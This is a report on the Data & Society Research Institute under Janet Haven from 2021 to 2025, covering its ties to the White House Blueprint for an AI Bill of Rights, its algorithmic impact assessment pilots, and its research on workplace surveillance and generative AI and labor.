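# Data &amp; Society Research Institute under Janet Haven, 2021 to 2025

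## The institute, its director and the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Data & Society Research Institute is a nonprofit in New York that uses social science to study how data-driven systems, automation and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013. That December, Boing Boing's *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* (2013) reported the institute's search for its first fellows. The institute launched publicly in 2014.

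Janet Haven has been the institute's executive director since September 2017. She began in technology start-ups in Central Europe, then spent over a decade at the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros, where she oversaw funding for work on technology and human rights. She was the institute's director of programs and strategy before becoming executive director, according to Data & Society. The institute's founder stayed on as president of the board until October 2022, when Data & Society (2022) announced that she would leave the board the following March and become an advisor.

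The institute had about forty staff at that point, and Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 46 staff and researchers. In the year to May 2025 it took in $6.6 million and spent $6.7 million, according to Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2026). Three unnamed donors supplied about 64% of the income, up from 46% a year earlier. The annual report lists supporters including the Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett foundations and Open Society, where Haven used to work. Microsoft paid for the institute's founding and made its last grant in 2017. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) describes a written gift policy that the institute has applied since January 2020. Under the policy, the institute takes no anonymous donations, though a donor may stay anonymous to the public, and it refuses donors whose conduct clashes with its values. The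 policy does not address the institute's reliance on a few donors. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the institute's reserves free of donor conditions fell from $7.5 million to $3.6 million, while its total net assets held at about $10 million.

The institute's researchers rely heavily on interviews and ethnography, the long first-hand observation of people where they live and work. In 2025 they did fieldwork in Atlanta, western Pennsylvania, Virginia and California. One program, AI on the Ground, studies how people build, use and govern AI in practice. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) has tested assessment methods in the field since 2023, and other staff work on labor, climate and democracy. The institute calls its approach sociotechnical, meaning that it treats a technology and the people, institutions and rules around it as one system, on the view that nobody can explain either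 part alone. This kind of work is good at showing how a harm comes about in a particular workplace or town, but much less good at showing how common the harm is.

### The Blueprint and the people who wrote it

In October 2021 Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), published an opinion article in Wired. In the White House's official copy, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021), they promised to draw up such a bill over the coming months. They began with a public request for information on biometrics, the technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their face, voice, gestures or heart rate.

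A year of consultation followed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, described it to Hendrix (2022) in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It included private meetings with companies and campaigners, among them a group of high school students, as well as public panels, listening sessions and an outside analysis of the responses on biometrics. Separately, OSTP went through the draft with agencies across the government until all of them were comfortable with the wording. Data & Society also filed a comment.

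OSTP released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. Its 73 pages set out five principles:

- Safe and Effective Systems: an automated system should work, and should not endanger people.
- Algorithmic Discrimination Protections: it should not treat people worse because of their race, sex or similar traits.
- Data Privacy: it should collect no data without good reason, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
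- Notice and Explanation: people should know when a system is in use and how it reaches decisions that affect them.
- Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being when the system fails.

Most of the Blueprint describes what each principle would require in practice and gives examples of organizations that already do it. The drafters deliberately wrote "automated systems" rather than "AI". Venkatasubramanian explained that what counted as AI in October 2022 might have changed by November, and ChatGPT came out on November 30.

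Several of the people behind the Blueprint had ties to the institute. Nelson had sat on its advisory board since 2014 and joined its board of directors in October 2016 (Data & Society, *Welcoming Alondra Nelson*, 2016). She left for OSTP in February 2021 (Data & Society, 2021). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College and a coauthor of the Blueprint, was a fellow of the institute in 2015 and 2016 and then an affiliate until July 2021, when she started at OSTP. Her curriculum vitae also lists grants of $185,000 from Ford and $189,000 from MacArthur for "OSTP Data and Democracy Support" (Friedler, 2025). Both foundations support the institute.

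Venkatasubramanian, another coauthor, shared a federal research grant on algorithmic fairness with Friedler and boyd from 2016 to 2020, and the three cowrote a 2019 paper, with others, on fairness in sociotechnical systems. On October 19, 2022, fifteen days after the release, Data & Society (2022) announced that he had joined its board.

Nothing about this is improper on its face. People who had spent years studying discrimination by software were an obvious choice to write a federal document about it, and many of them had passed through the same few institutions. But Nelson had helped govern the institute for more than four years and would likely have known its views without reading its public comment, so a resemblance between the comment and the Blueprint is weaker evidence that one influenced the other.

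There are two such resemblances, and the evidence for them differs in quality. For the first, the Blueprint cites the institute's work on algorithmic impact assessment, set out in the 2021 report *Assembling Accountability*. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured inquiry, before or during use, into how an automated system may affect people and who must answer for it. The citation is documented evidence of a modest influence.

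The second concerns communities. In its comment, the institute had urged a commitment to "community and justice-informed uses of algorithmic systems". The drafters wrote that the effects of automated systems may be "most readily visible at the community level", and they gave communities, from neighborhoods to social networks to Indigenous groups, the same claim to protection and redress as individuals. This was a departure from American law, which has mostly protected people as individuals. If software repeatedly sends police patrols to one district, its residents as a group have a grievance even when no single resident can prove a wrong. Haven noted, correctly, that the institute had recommended this emphasis, but a year of listening sessions and Nelson's own scholarship on race and technology could have led the drafters to the same emphasis without the institute's recommendation.

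### A statement of values, and the complaint that it had no teeth

Haven published *How to Read the White House's Blueprint* on the day the White House released the document. She described the Blueprint as a "national values statement", not a law or a regulatory framework, and wrote that nobody could enforce it in its current form (Haven, 2022). She valued that it starts from rights. Other approaches to governing AI start from trust, safety, ethics or responsibility, words that she thought leave more room for interpretation. The Blueprint puts algorithmic discrimination in the language of American civil rights law, which has a long history of statutes and court cases.

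Her other main point was that transparency differs from accountability. Transparency means that people can find out when and how someone has used a system on them. Accountability means that they can seek redress, and changes to the system, when it does harm. If a landlord turns away a tenant because of a score from screening software, the tenant learns under Notice and Explanation that there was a score and roughly where it came from, but the refusal stands unless someone can overturn it. Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback lets the tenant take the case to a person with that power. Haven thought that writing both transparency and accountability into a list of core values opened a way to shift power over these systems.

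The distinction is a good one, but it also counts against the Blueprint, because a tenant could not sue under either the fourth or the fifth principle. Any redress available in October 2022 came from older laws on housing, credit and employment.

Wired's report on the release called the Blueprint toothless against big technology companies, and other critics predicted that the private sector would ignore it unless Congress passed a law. As an example of the limits of existing powers, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, can act against an employer that uses HireVue's hiring software but not against HireVue itself. Venkatasubramanian replied that the Labor Department could set hiring conditions for any company with a federal contract. That power is useful, but it doesn't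 cover companies without federal contracts.

Two weeks after the release, the White House (2022) published a page of praise for the Blueprint from Haven, civil rights groups, members of Congress and two software industry trade associations. The associations' praise is roughly what one would expect if their member companies had concluded that the Blueprint would cost them nothing, though it does not prove the critics right.

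The privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn objected for a different reason. He thought the Blueprint would normalize AI surveillance. The Blueprint said surveillance should be necessary and proportionate, but it did not prohibit any use of the technology outright. Haven's post did not address this objection, but within a year her institute was asking for bans.

She answered the charge that the Blueprint was toothless by describing it as "a call to action" and saying that the principles still had to be given "the power of law and enforceability". A reply to the critics in Context's *AI Bill of Rights* added that much of what became the US Bill of Rights was not enforceable at first either. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the states ratified those amendments as law in 1791 and judges could later apply them without a further act of Congress, whereas the Blueprint needed such an act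 from the start.

Engler defended the Blueprint better. He argued that the first Trump administration had worked hard on AI, issuing two executive orders and funding a good deal of research, but had never set out broadly what the government owed to people harmed by algorithms. He sympathized with anyone tired of AI principles, but thought a statement of them was "fundamentally different when the White House does it", and he credited the drafters with thoroughness and care. In October 2022, it was still unclear whether federal agencies would have to act on the Blueprint.

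### From principles to federal rules, and back

In May 2023 OSTP asked the public what a national AI strategy should contain. Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023) urged the office to put the Blueprint into effect. Brian Chen, Serena Oduro and Friedler signed the response that July. Friedler, a coauthor of the Blueprint, had left OSTP in December 2022 and was by then a senior policy fellow at the institute.

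Their first proposal was to apply the Blueprint's protections across the federal government, with no exception for law enforcement, through guidance that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for agencies, was already preparing. They also wanted bias tests and impact assessments added to agencies' yearly inventory of their AI uses, and they had evidence that the inventory was incomplete. The Justice Department had left out a tool that scores prisoners' risk, although its own research arm had found racial bias in it. The Department of Homeland Security had left out the facial recognition in an app for asylum seekers, which worked badly for Black applicants.

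The other five proposals went beyond the Blueprint. Under them, the government would steer AI toward chosen social goals, ban it where the harm is too great, limit job losses, pay for scientific and sociotechnical expertise, and press Congress for legislation. The bans would cover police use of software said to read emotions, and constant monitoring as a condition of getting work, housing or schooling.

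The three based this on an argument about the word "risk". A risk is a chance of harm, they wrote, and some of the harms of AI are close to certain, such as the energy that large language models consume and the badly paid work of labeling their data. Careful risk management would leave both in place. The energy example holds up reasonably well, though the amount varies with the model and its power supply. The labor example does not, because low pay is a term of a contract and can be changed, as the three concede a few pages later when they propose to turn the same work into well-paid American jobs.

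They also cited the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in support of a sociotechnical approach. In April 2022, the secretary of commerce had appointed Haven and 26 others to the committee to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office (Data & Society, 2022). She served until 2025 and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety, according to Data & Society's *Janet Haven*. The committee's agreement with the institute is therefore not quite independent support, although she was one of 27 members.

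In an executive order on AI signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden told OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. He listed practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, including public consultation, checks for algorithmic discrimination, notice to the public, and human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. The order is the best evidence that the Blueprint mattered. Within thirteen months of the Blueprint's release, a president had used it to instruct his own agencies, though not to regulate private companies.

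There is less evidence that the institute made a difference. A coalition of civil rights organizations had asked for the same use of the OMB guidance in June 2023, a month before the institute did, and The Leadership Conference, which speaks for such groups, sent OSTP similar requests. The guidance was coming regardless. The institute did participate steadily. Friedler, Haven and Chen explained the order and OMB's draft guidance in a Brookings article that November, and in December Friedler and Chen sent OMB the institute's comments on the draft.

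The institute has claimed more influence for the Blueprint than this. For the first anniversary, Data & Society held an event with Nelson and both coauthors, and announced that it had seen the document's influence "across state legislatures, in federal agencies, and through executive actions". The National Academy of Medicine's biography, *Alondra Nelson, PhD, MPhil*, calls the Blueprint a cornerstone of Biden's order. That is fair for the section on government use, but much of the order dealt with other things, including reports that companies had to file when they trained the largest models. A state bill with a similar principle may owe something to the Blueprint, to European law, or to the research that the Blueprint drew on, and the institute's announcement is not enough to tell which.

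OMB issued its final rules in March 2024 and gave agencies until December 1 of that year to comply. Before using AI as a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, an agency had to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and arrange for continuing human oversight. If the decisions affected people's rights, the agency also had to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, consult affected communities, offer a way to appeal and, where practicable, let people opt for a human instead. The rules made most of the Blueprint binding on agencies, although senior officials could grant waivers and the rules did not cover national security systems.

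Seven weeks after that deadline, on January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order. The OMB rules stayed in place until April 3, when OMB replaced them with a memorandum meant to speed up the use of AI in government. For what the new rules call "high-impact" AI, agencies must still test systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train staff, keep human oversight, seek feedback from users and the public, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. OMB gave them until April 2026 to put these practices in place. The new rules dropped the right to opt out and the separate duties to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

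The result is odd given Haven's 2022 reading of the Blueprint. Impact assessment, the method her institute had worked on, survived a change of government, and so did appeal to a human, which in her view separated accountability from transparency. The civil rights framing, which she had thought was the Blueprint's great strength, did not survive. All of these rules bind federal agencies. The critics were right about private companies, because Biden left office without a statute to enforce the five principles against them.

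The institute has since looked for other audiences. In 2025 it published a brief against a federal ban on state AI laws, worked with state leaders in Colorado and California, and told the House Oversight Committee that the government's adoption of AI threatened the rule of law. In May 2026 it announced AI Civics, a two-year, $2 million program that will teach people how to influence local decisions about AI, starting in public libraries (Data & Society, 2026).

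## Algorithmic impact assessments: the framework and the field tests

The work cited in the Blueprint came from the institute's AI on the Ground program. Data & Society's *AI on the Ground* lists current projects on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, scientists who use AI in the laboratory, and the making of AI benchmarks. Madeleine Clare Elish led the program first, Jacob Metcalf was its director by 2023, and Ranjit Singh followed him. All three, with Emanuel Moss and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, wrote Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, published in June 2021, and a companion paper for that year's ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

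### How an assessment can miss the harm

*Assembling Accountability* compared assessments that governments and companies already make in other fields, including city budgets, the environment, human rights and privacy. Its main finding was a gap between the harms people suffer and "impacts", the measurements that stand in for those harms. If hiring software makes more mistakes about women than about men, the difference in error rates is the impact, and the harm is that a woman unfairly loses the chance of a job.

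The five argue that the choice of what to measure depends on who will have to answer for the results. They call this the "co-construction" of impacts and accountability. Two of their cases make the idea easier to see.

In 2018 Facebook hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after more than half a million Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported effects on rights including security, privacy and standard of living. Their report did not contain the word "refugee", and Facebook was free to accept or ignore the recommendations. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It also hired consultants, but it had to satisfy the Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse the permit.

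Both companies paid their assessors, so payment doesn't explain the difference. Only Anadarko faced a "forum", a term the five take from the scholar Mark Bovens. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that audits itself voluntarily is both actor and forum. The five think such audits are useful but do not count them as accountability.

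They add what they call the specification dilemma, which is that a system can do harm by working exactly as intended as well as by failing. Accuracy tests will catch the kind of facial recognition error that can put the wrong man in jail, but they won't catch the harm done when a system that works perfectly frightens people away from a protest.

This account of the problem is persuasive, but the proposed solution is thinner. The five decline to recommend any particular form of assessment and want the parties to agree on one by consensus, but a company selling surveillance software and the people that software monitors may have little to agree on. Environmental assessment, the most developed of their examples, got its force from an act of Congress and then from decades of lawsuits, as they point out.

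*Assembling Accountability* offers a checklist of ten components that every impact assessment has, with the ways each can fail. The institute's first field test shows how the checklist works.

### San José's street cameras

Data & Society launched AIMLab in May 2023 with money from the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. In the announcement by Data & Society (2023), Metcalf said that "we urgently need ways to reliably measure" what algorithmic systems do to people. The lab's first partner was the city of San José, California.

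That July the city council had told staff to find out whether software could enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. From December the city drove a camera-equipped vehicle around its District 10, and companies used the footage to train software to recognize objects, including potholes, illegal dumping and vehicles with people living in them. The city's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, said the city wanted to identify those vehicles, according to Government Technology. Young and Kneese, who both work at the institute, recount in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2025) that the city's digital privacy office expected objections and worked with AIMLab to hear them from residents before any wider use.

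| Component | What it settles | San José |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | What gives the assessment authority | The city's own AI policy, which calls for assessments of medium- and high-risk proposals |
| Actors and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | The Information Technology Department ran the pilot, and the privacy office sits inside that department |
| Catalyzing event | What sets it off | The council's instruction, and the privacy office's expectation of objections |
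| Time frame | When it happens | During the pilot, with the camera already on the road |
| Public access | Who can see it | Partner organizations; the sessions were not public |
| Public consultation | Who has a say | Residents and community groups, many concerned with immigrant rights |
| Method | How assessors find things out | Discussion with residents |
| Assessors | Who carries it out | AIMLab, with the privacy office |
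| Impacts | What stands in for harm | Mainly how accurately the software recognized each object |
| Harms and redress | What may happen to people, and what they can do about it | Residents feared penalties for people living in vehicles; they could send the city comments |

The second row is the weakest. City of San José describes a respectable process on paper, with a risk review, an impact assessment for riskier proposals and a public register of algorithms. But the department that wanted the cameras also housed the office that would hear complaints, which the five call actor/forum collapse. The council could have served as an outside forum, although it had asked for the technology.

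The last two rows show the gap between impact and harm. City staff checked the software's results against the footage and found that it recognized lived-in vehicles with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 97% for potholes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By that measure, the problem was poor detection, and the obvious remedy was to improve the software. But a more accurate detector would also have made it easier for the city to penalize people instead of helping them find housing, which residents told AIMLab they feared.

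The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* barred the city from using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, and required staff to delete it or blur faces and license plates within a month. Police could not monitor the cameras but could ask for stored footage.

### Did the city drop it?

On March 25, 2024, while the assessment was still under way, The Guardian published a front-page article by Todd Feathers about San Jose's project to identify tents and lived-in vehicles. He called the project the first of its kind in the country. Planetizen's *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (2024) noted that the city's housing department and nonprofits that help homeless people told him they had not been involved. Young and Kneese write that the city had directly contacted organizations representing homeless people. Both accounts may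 be true, since the city could have contacted some groups and missed others.

According to Young and Kneese, the city then shifted its goals away from lived-in vehicles and encampments and toward road safety, more because of the article than the assessment.

The record supports them on encampments. The Department of Transportation's summary of the city's status report says the city removed encampment detection from the pilot because of privacy concerns and limited capacity. For lived-in vehicles, it reports only the poor test result. On September 29, 2025, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still named lived-in vehicles among the things the cameras' AI was "trained to spot". Dorsey (2025) repeated this on local television news the same day in *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*.

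The press release may have described the pilot as the city first designed it. The city's plans for the second phase concern bike lanes and sidewalks, and StateScoop's *AI now powers street hazard detection in San Jose, Calif* gives traffic cones and construction signs as examples. Neither rules out lived-in vehicles. The city did drop encampments, but its documents do not establish the institute's claim that it also dropped lived-in vehicles. Removals may not be permanent, either. The city also took graffiti out of the first phase, but in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, a fellow working in the mayor's office lists graffiti among the things the cameras can detect.

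It is even harder to say what caused the change. The newspaper article certainly put pressure on the city, and the institute has no obvious reason to shade the story when it gives the paper more credit than itself. But the software was also wrong about lived-in vehicles most of the time, which made it easy to give up. By August 2024 the city also had a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation for work on road hazards such as blocked bike lanes (Andrews, 2024, *San José applies AI to improve street safety*). Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit partner in the project, attributes a further shift toward bike lanes to residents' comments in 2025. Young and Kneese say road safety had already come up as a priority in their own sessions. The assessment may have helped, but nothing in the record isolates its effect.

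### Two chatbots

AIMLab's other pilots dealt with chatbots. From November 2023 to February 2024, it worked with the Mozilla Foundation and a South African nonprofit then called Kwanele on Zuzi, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to help survivors of gender-based violence understand their legal options. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* describes two two-hour workshops, held in English with 27 participants, including eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, and six survivors. In the first workshop, participants imagined a character called T who turns to the chatbot after an attack, and worked out what T might ask and how a bad answer could hurt her. In the second, they tried Zuzi.

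Participants said the chatbot, Zuzi, got stuck in loops and misunderstood slang. It told people not to share personal details and then asked where they were. Participants also raised the risk that an abuser might check the phone. They found the advice to talk to someone you trust condescending, because many survivors have no such person. One participant felt that the chatbot's questions were like a police interrogation. Others liked Zuzi, and one compared it to "an older sister with legal knowledge".

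Kwanele promised modest improvements, including clearer formatting, better definitions of abuse and consent, and a review of how Zuzi handled referrals. It made no formal changes during the assessment. Some participants had doubted that a chatbot was the right tool, and the developers mostly wanted feedback that would improve the model.

The case report counts two members of the police among the participants, but it also includes police officers in the list of people AIMLab did not consult. This is a contradiction unless the list's closing words, "in remote or non-English-speaking regions", apply to everyone on it. The selection of participants is a bigger problem. Kwanele invited people from its own community, and none of the participants were children, although many of the scenarios involved children in crisis.

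AIMLab's third pilot was with a company owned by a private equity firm. The company sells consultations with psychics and life coaches and was developing Zenith, a chatbot with several personas that offered tarot readings, astrology and relationship advice. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report*, 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco, most of them media studies majors in one class, tested Zenith in two online workshops. In the first, they suggested prompts while a facilitator shared a screen. In the second, they tried more personas in groups or alone.

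They worried about privacy, emotional dependence and what Zenith would do if someone mentioned self-harm. They also said they were often more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger, which makes the privacy worry more serious. The company treated the exercise as free user testing and still planned to unlock new personas to keep people using the product. The product manager nevertheless found the assessment valuable because it recorded risks that colleagues had dismissed, and called it "leverage in internal discussions". Nobody consulted the human psychics, whose work Zenith might replace.

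*Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* concludes from Data & Society's three pilots that people without technical training can find risks that technical audits alone would miss. It is well supported that they can find risks. It is plausible that audits alone would miss them, especially those involving the shared phones and the interrogation, but the case reports describe no technical audit of either chatbot for comparison. The pilots also fell short of the lab's goal. At its launch, the lab promised to show that the effects of these systems could be measured, but by late 2024 the guide to its method, written after 18 months of trials, said that the process "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system".

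### Nobody has to listen

The most obvious objection to these assessments is that the organization being assessed can ignore them. The institute acknowledged at AIMLab's launch that assessments don't automatically prevent harm. After the pilots, Young and Kneese wrote that assessments "cannot on their own guarantee redress or halt deployments". They found that organizations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to residents' documented concerns.

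Young and Kneese propose four remedies. Assessors should report directly to senior decision-makers, hold sessions in public and publish early findings, and work with journalists and advocacy groups. They should also treat a slower project as a benefit, because delay gives city staff time to hear from residents and change their minds. The case for openness is the strongest, since San José officials told the institute that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of The Guardian's concerns. The case for delay is weaker when the same cameras also do useful work, such as finding potholes. Young and Kneese acknowledge a drawback to working with journalists: assessors usually need the organization's permission to examine a system, and an organization that expects bad press may refuse it. A city or company could still say no even if assessors adopted all four remedies.

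In 2024 Data & Society published its method as a free guide, the *Impact Engagement Toolkit*, mainly for city employees. It calls for two 90-minute sessions with each community group, interpreters, gift cards for participants, a fee for the group and, ideally, childcare. A small department with no data scientists could manage this. A natural audience for the toolkit is the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José helped to found. The coalition has no connection with GovAI, the research center in Oxford. The toolkit recommends starting before a city has settled on a system, but it also lists a "PR Emergency" as an occasion for an assessment, and a city that starts then will probably be looking for reassurance.

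### What a legal duty adds

A law can compel compliance, which AIMLab could not. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the result and tell applicants that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine them $500 for a first offense and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The required audit is narrower than an impact assessment because the law specifies in advance which impacts count.

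For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use them.

A missing audit doesn't prove that any of the 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision, and Legal Reader points out that employers make that judgment themselves. An applicant who finds no notice cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the rules. The number of violators could be anywhere from none to all 373, and this uncertainty is a worse fault in the law than low compliance would be.

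For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who work under the law and concluded that it had not produced an effective system of audits. Its definitions were too loose, even on who counts as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Three years earlier, *Assembling Accountability* had listed this failure as "legal endogeneity", in which a regulator demands compliance and then lets companies decide what compliance means. Metcalf worked on both, so the agreement is not independent, but the student investigators' counts point to the same conclusion.

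Enforcement may get stricter. After a comptroller's audit criticized the city's efforts, DLA Piper advised employers in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) to prepare for closer scrutiny.

Colorado tried to cover the private companies that the federal rules leave out. Its 2024 AI law required yearly impact assessments from businesses that use AI in important decisions about jobs, housing or credit. The state attorney general could demand to see the assessments, but businesses did not have to publish them. In 2025, before any business had to complete one, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, giving its opponents another legislative session to change it.

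## Research on workers and on testing generative AI

The institute's Labor Futures program mostly studies how software affects people after they are hired. Aiha Nguyen leads the program and has expanded its research on algorithmic management, according to Data & Society's *Aiha Nguyen*. Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate or discipline workers.

The program's central claim is that employers can gain a great deal of control over workers without cutting jobs. An employer collects data through location trackers, keystroke loggers, motion sensors or paper forms. Software then turns the data into a productivity target, rating, schedule or rate of pay. The employer can see how this works, but the worker sees only the result and may not know what to challenge. For example, if a shop's software predicts a slow Tuesday, the manager might cancel a clerk's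 shift the night before. The clerk still has a job but loses that shift's pay, and so bears the cost of the slow day instead of the shop.

### Watching people work

For *The Constant Boss* (2021), Nguyen spoke with workers, unions, worker rights organizations and privacy specialists. She found that monitoring sped up work, made jobs less secure, passed costs and risks from employers to workers, and worsened racial profiling. She wanted lawmakers to extend data protection to workers as well as consumers, and to consider harms other than bias. The second recommendation matters for laws like New York's because a warehouse quota that injures everyone equally would pass a bias audit.

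Unions and advocacy groups mostly hear from people with complaints, so Nguyen's sources could not show how often monitoring causes problems. A driver whose employer tracks the van but hardly uses the data has little reason to contact these groups.

A second study, *At the Digital Doorstep* (Nguyen and Zelickson, 2022), is based on interviews with delivery drivers and owners of video doorbells across the United States. It focuses on Amazon's Ring cameras and on Amazon Flex, whose drivers use their own cars and work as independent contractors. It found that customers had started to act like bosses. They watched drivers, gave them instructions and punished them by complaining to the retailer, posting the footage online or calling the police.

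In Marketplace's *What the era of "doorbell surveillance" means for delivery drivers* (2022), Nguyen described a customer who checked her app three to five times a day when expecting a package. Some drivers waved at the camera without knowing whether anyone was home, and one apologized to it after knocking something over. VICE's *Ring Cameras Are Being Used to Control and Surveil Overworked Delivery Workers* quotes the study's point that Amazon turned the cost of supervision into revenue. Customers buy the camera, pay for the subscription and do the supervising themselves.

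Drivers also told the researchers that they liked seeing a camera, because the footage could support their account if a customer attacked them or accused them of theft. Nguyen takes this as a sign of how precarious the work is. She is partly right, but drivers with permanent contracts and full benefits would probably still want a recording when they deliver to strangers' homes.

The institute's summary describes the monitoring, instruction and punishment of workers as the cameras' "primary use in practice", which the interviews can't establish. Interviews can show that some customers do these things, how drivers respond, and that Black drivers felt more closely watched than others. Finding out how much of the cameras' use involves drivers at all would require a representative survey of owners or Amazon's own records.

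The program's 2023 work on employee wellness examined monitoring that workers sign up for. In Data & Society's *What's at Stake in Wellness Capitalism*, Tamara Nopper and Zelickson explain that a large company may offer more than ten health benefits, each from a vendor with its own rules for sharing data. They call this the "benefits maze". One product, MoveSpring, lets administrators see each worker's daily steps and pick out the least active. Some employers also penalize workers who decline to join a wellness program, which makes joining less voluntary. The MoveSpring example does not show whether employers have acted on this data, and Zelickson presents discrimination over lifestyle as something workers could reasonably worry about. Nopper adds that the two do not oppose all data collection, since protecting workers in a pandemic requires some.

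*Challenging Worker Datafication* (Mateescu, 2023) reviews the legal options for responding to the collection of workers' data, without original interviews. California gives employees of large businesses the right to see, correct and delete data about themselves, and to stop its sale, but learning that an algorithm has lowered one's pay does not restore it. Mateescu thinks such rights are useful but leave each worker to deal with many contracts and privacy notices alone.

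She gives more attention to rules that protect everyone in a workplace at once. New York and California limit warehouse quotas and forbid employers to fire people for missing a quota that interferes with bathroom or rest breaks. The legal scholar Veena Dubal wants to go further and ban the data collection that lets gig companies pay each worker at a different rate. The quota laws look like the best model, because an inspector doesn't need to understand the software to check whether workers get their breaks. Data & Society still held this position in an October 2025 policy brief, which argued that companies can comply with privacy law and still adopt technology that gives them more control over workers.

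### Generative AI and the value of work

In *Generative AI and Labor*, Nguyen and Mateescu (2024) applied the same argument to systems that produce text, images and sound. They thought the public debate about whether AI would replace or assist workers had missed how employers reorganize the work that remains.

They first claim that employers come to value the work less. For example, a company starts to generate its marketing copy with AI and asks its copywriter to make the drafts sound human. It then pays the copywriter less on the grounds that the machine did the writing, even if the draft needs heavy rewriting. Journalists in an industry survey similarly described staff taking on editing that freelancers used to do. The writer Laura Preston was one of several people who steered the messages of a real estate chatbot named Brenda, so part of the chatbot's apparent intelligence came from them.

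The second claim is that generative AI can give employers more control over workers. In a call center, software can analyze recorded calls, pick out the phrases that calmed angry customers, and prompt other workers to use them. The workers who had that skill lose some freedom to use their own judgment, and the company can use the same recordings to train a chatbot that may replace them. Nguyen and Mateescu also describe personnel software that summarizes employees' work and drafts their performance reviews. They admit that many of these uses were only beginning in 2024.

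Nguyen and Mateescu draw their evidence from academic studies, journalism, union sources and companies' own marketing. Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype* calls the result an "empirically grounded counternarrative" and notes that publications including The Guardian and Marie Claire have picked it up. The work is empirically grounded, but the evidence is mostly secondhand, and Nguyen and Mateescu favor cases that went badly. In one, an eating disorders helpline laid off its staff after they voted to unionize, and its chatbot then told callers to try losing weight. Such cases prove that the harm happens but not how often, since a collection of them would look much the same whether 2% of employers behaved this way or half did.

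Nguyen and Mateescu's account of the technology is also dated. They wrote that the consumer tools were still useful mainly for drafting emails, tutoring and general queries, and that generative AI merely summarizes its training data in response to prompts. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Any part of the argument that relies on the tools being worse than advertised gets weaker as they improve. The argument about pay does not rely on this and may get stronger, since a copywriter has less bargaining power when the tools write good drafts.

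Better tools can also help the people who use them. Nguyen and Mateescu borrow a definition from a call center study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who found that agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour, with novices gaining the most. Nguyen and Mateescu would ask whether any of this substantial benefit went into the agents' pay.

Nguyen and Mateescu want data rights to cover the data people generate by working, as well as information that identifies them. They suggest banning contracts that let a company use someone's image or voice forever, and perhaps creating a right to "retire" a synthetic copy. They also want unions to negotiate with technology companies directly, and governments to set rules for their own use of AI. Their model is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the writers bargained for control over the use of AI,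 and for credit and pay, rather than for a ban. Their data proposal is the most ambitious and the least developed. A recorded call contains the customer's words as well as the worker's, and the employer will claim the recording too, but they do not work out whose claim should take priority.

### What employment figures can test

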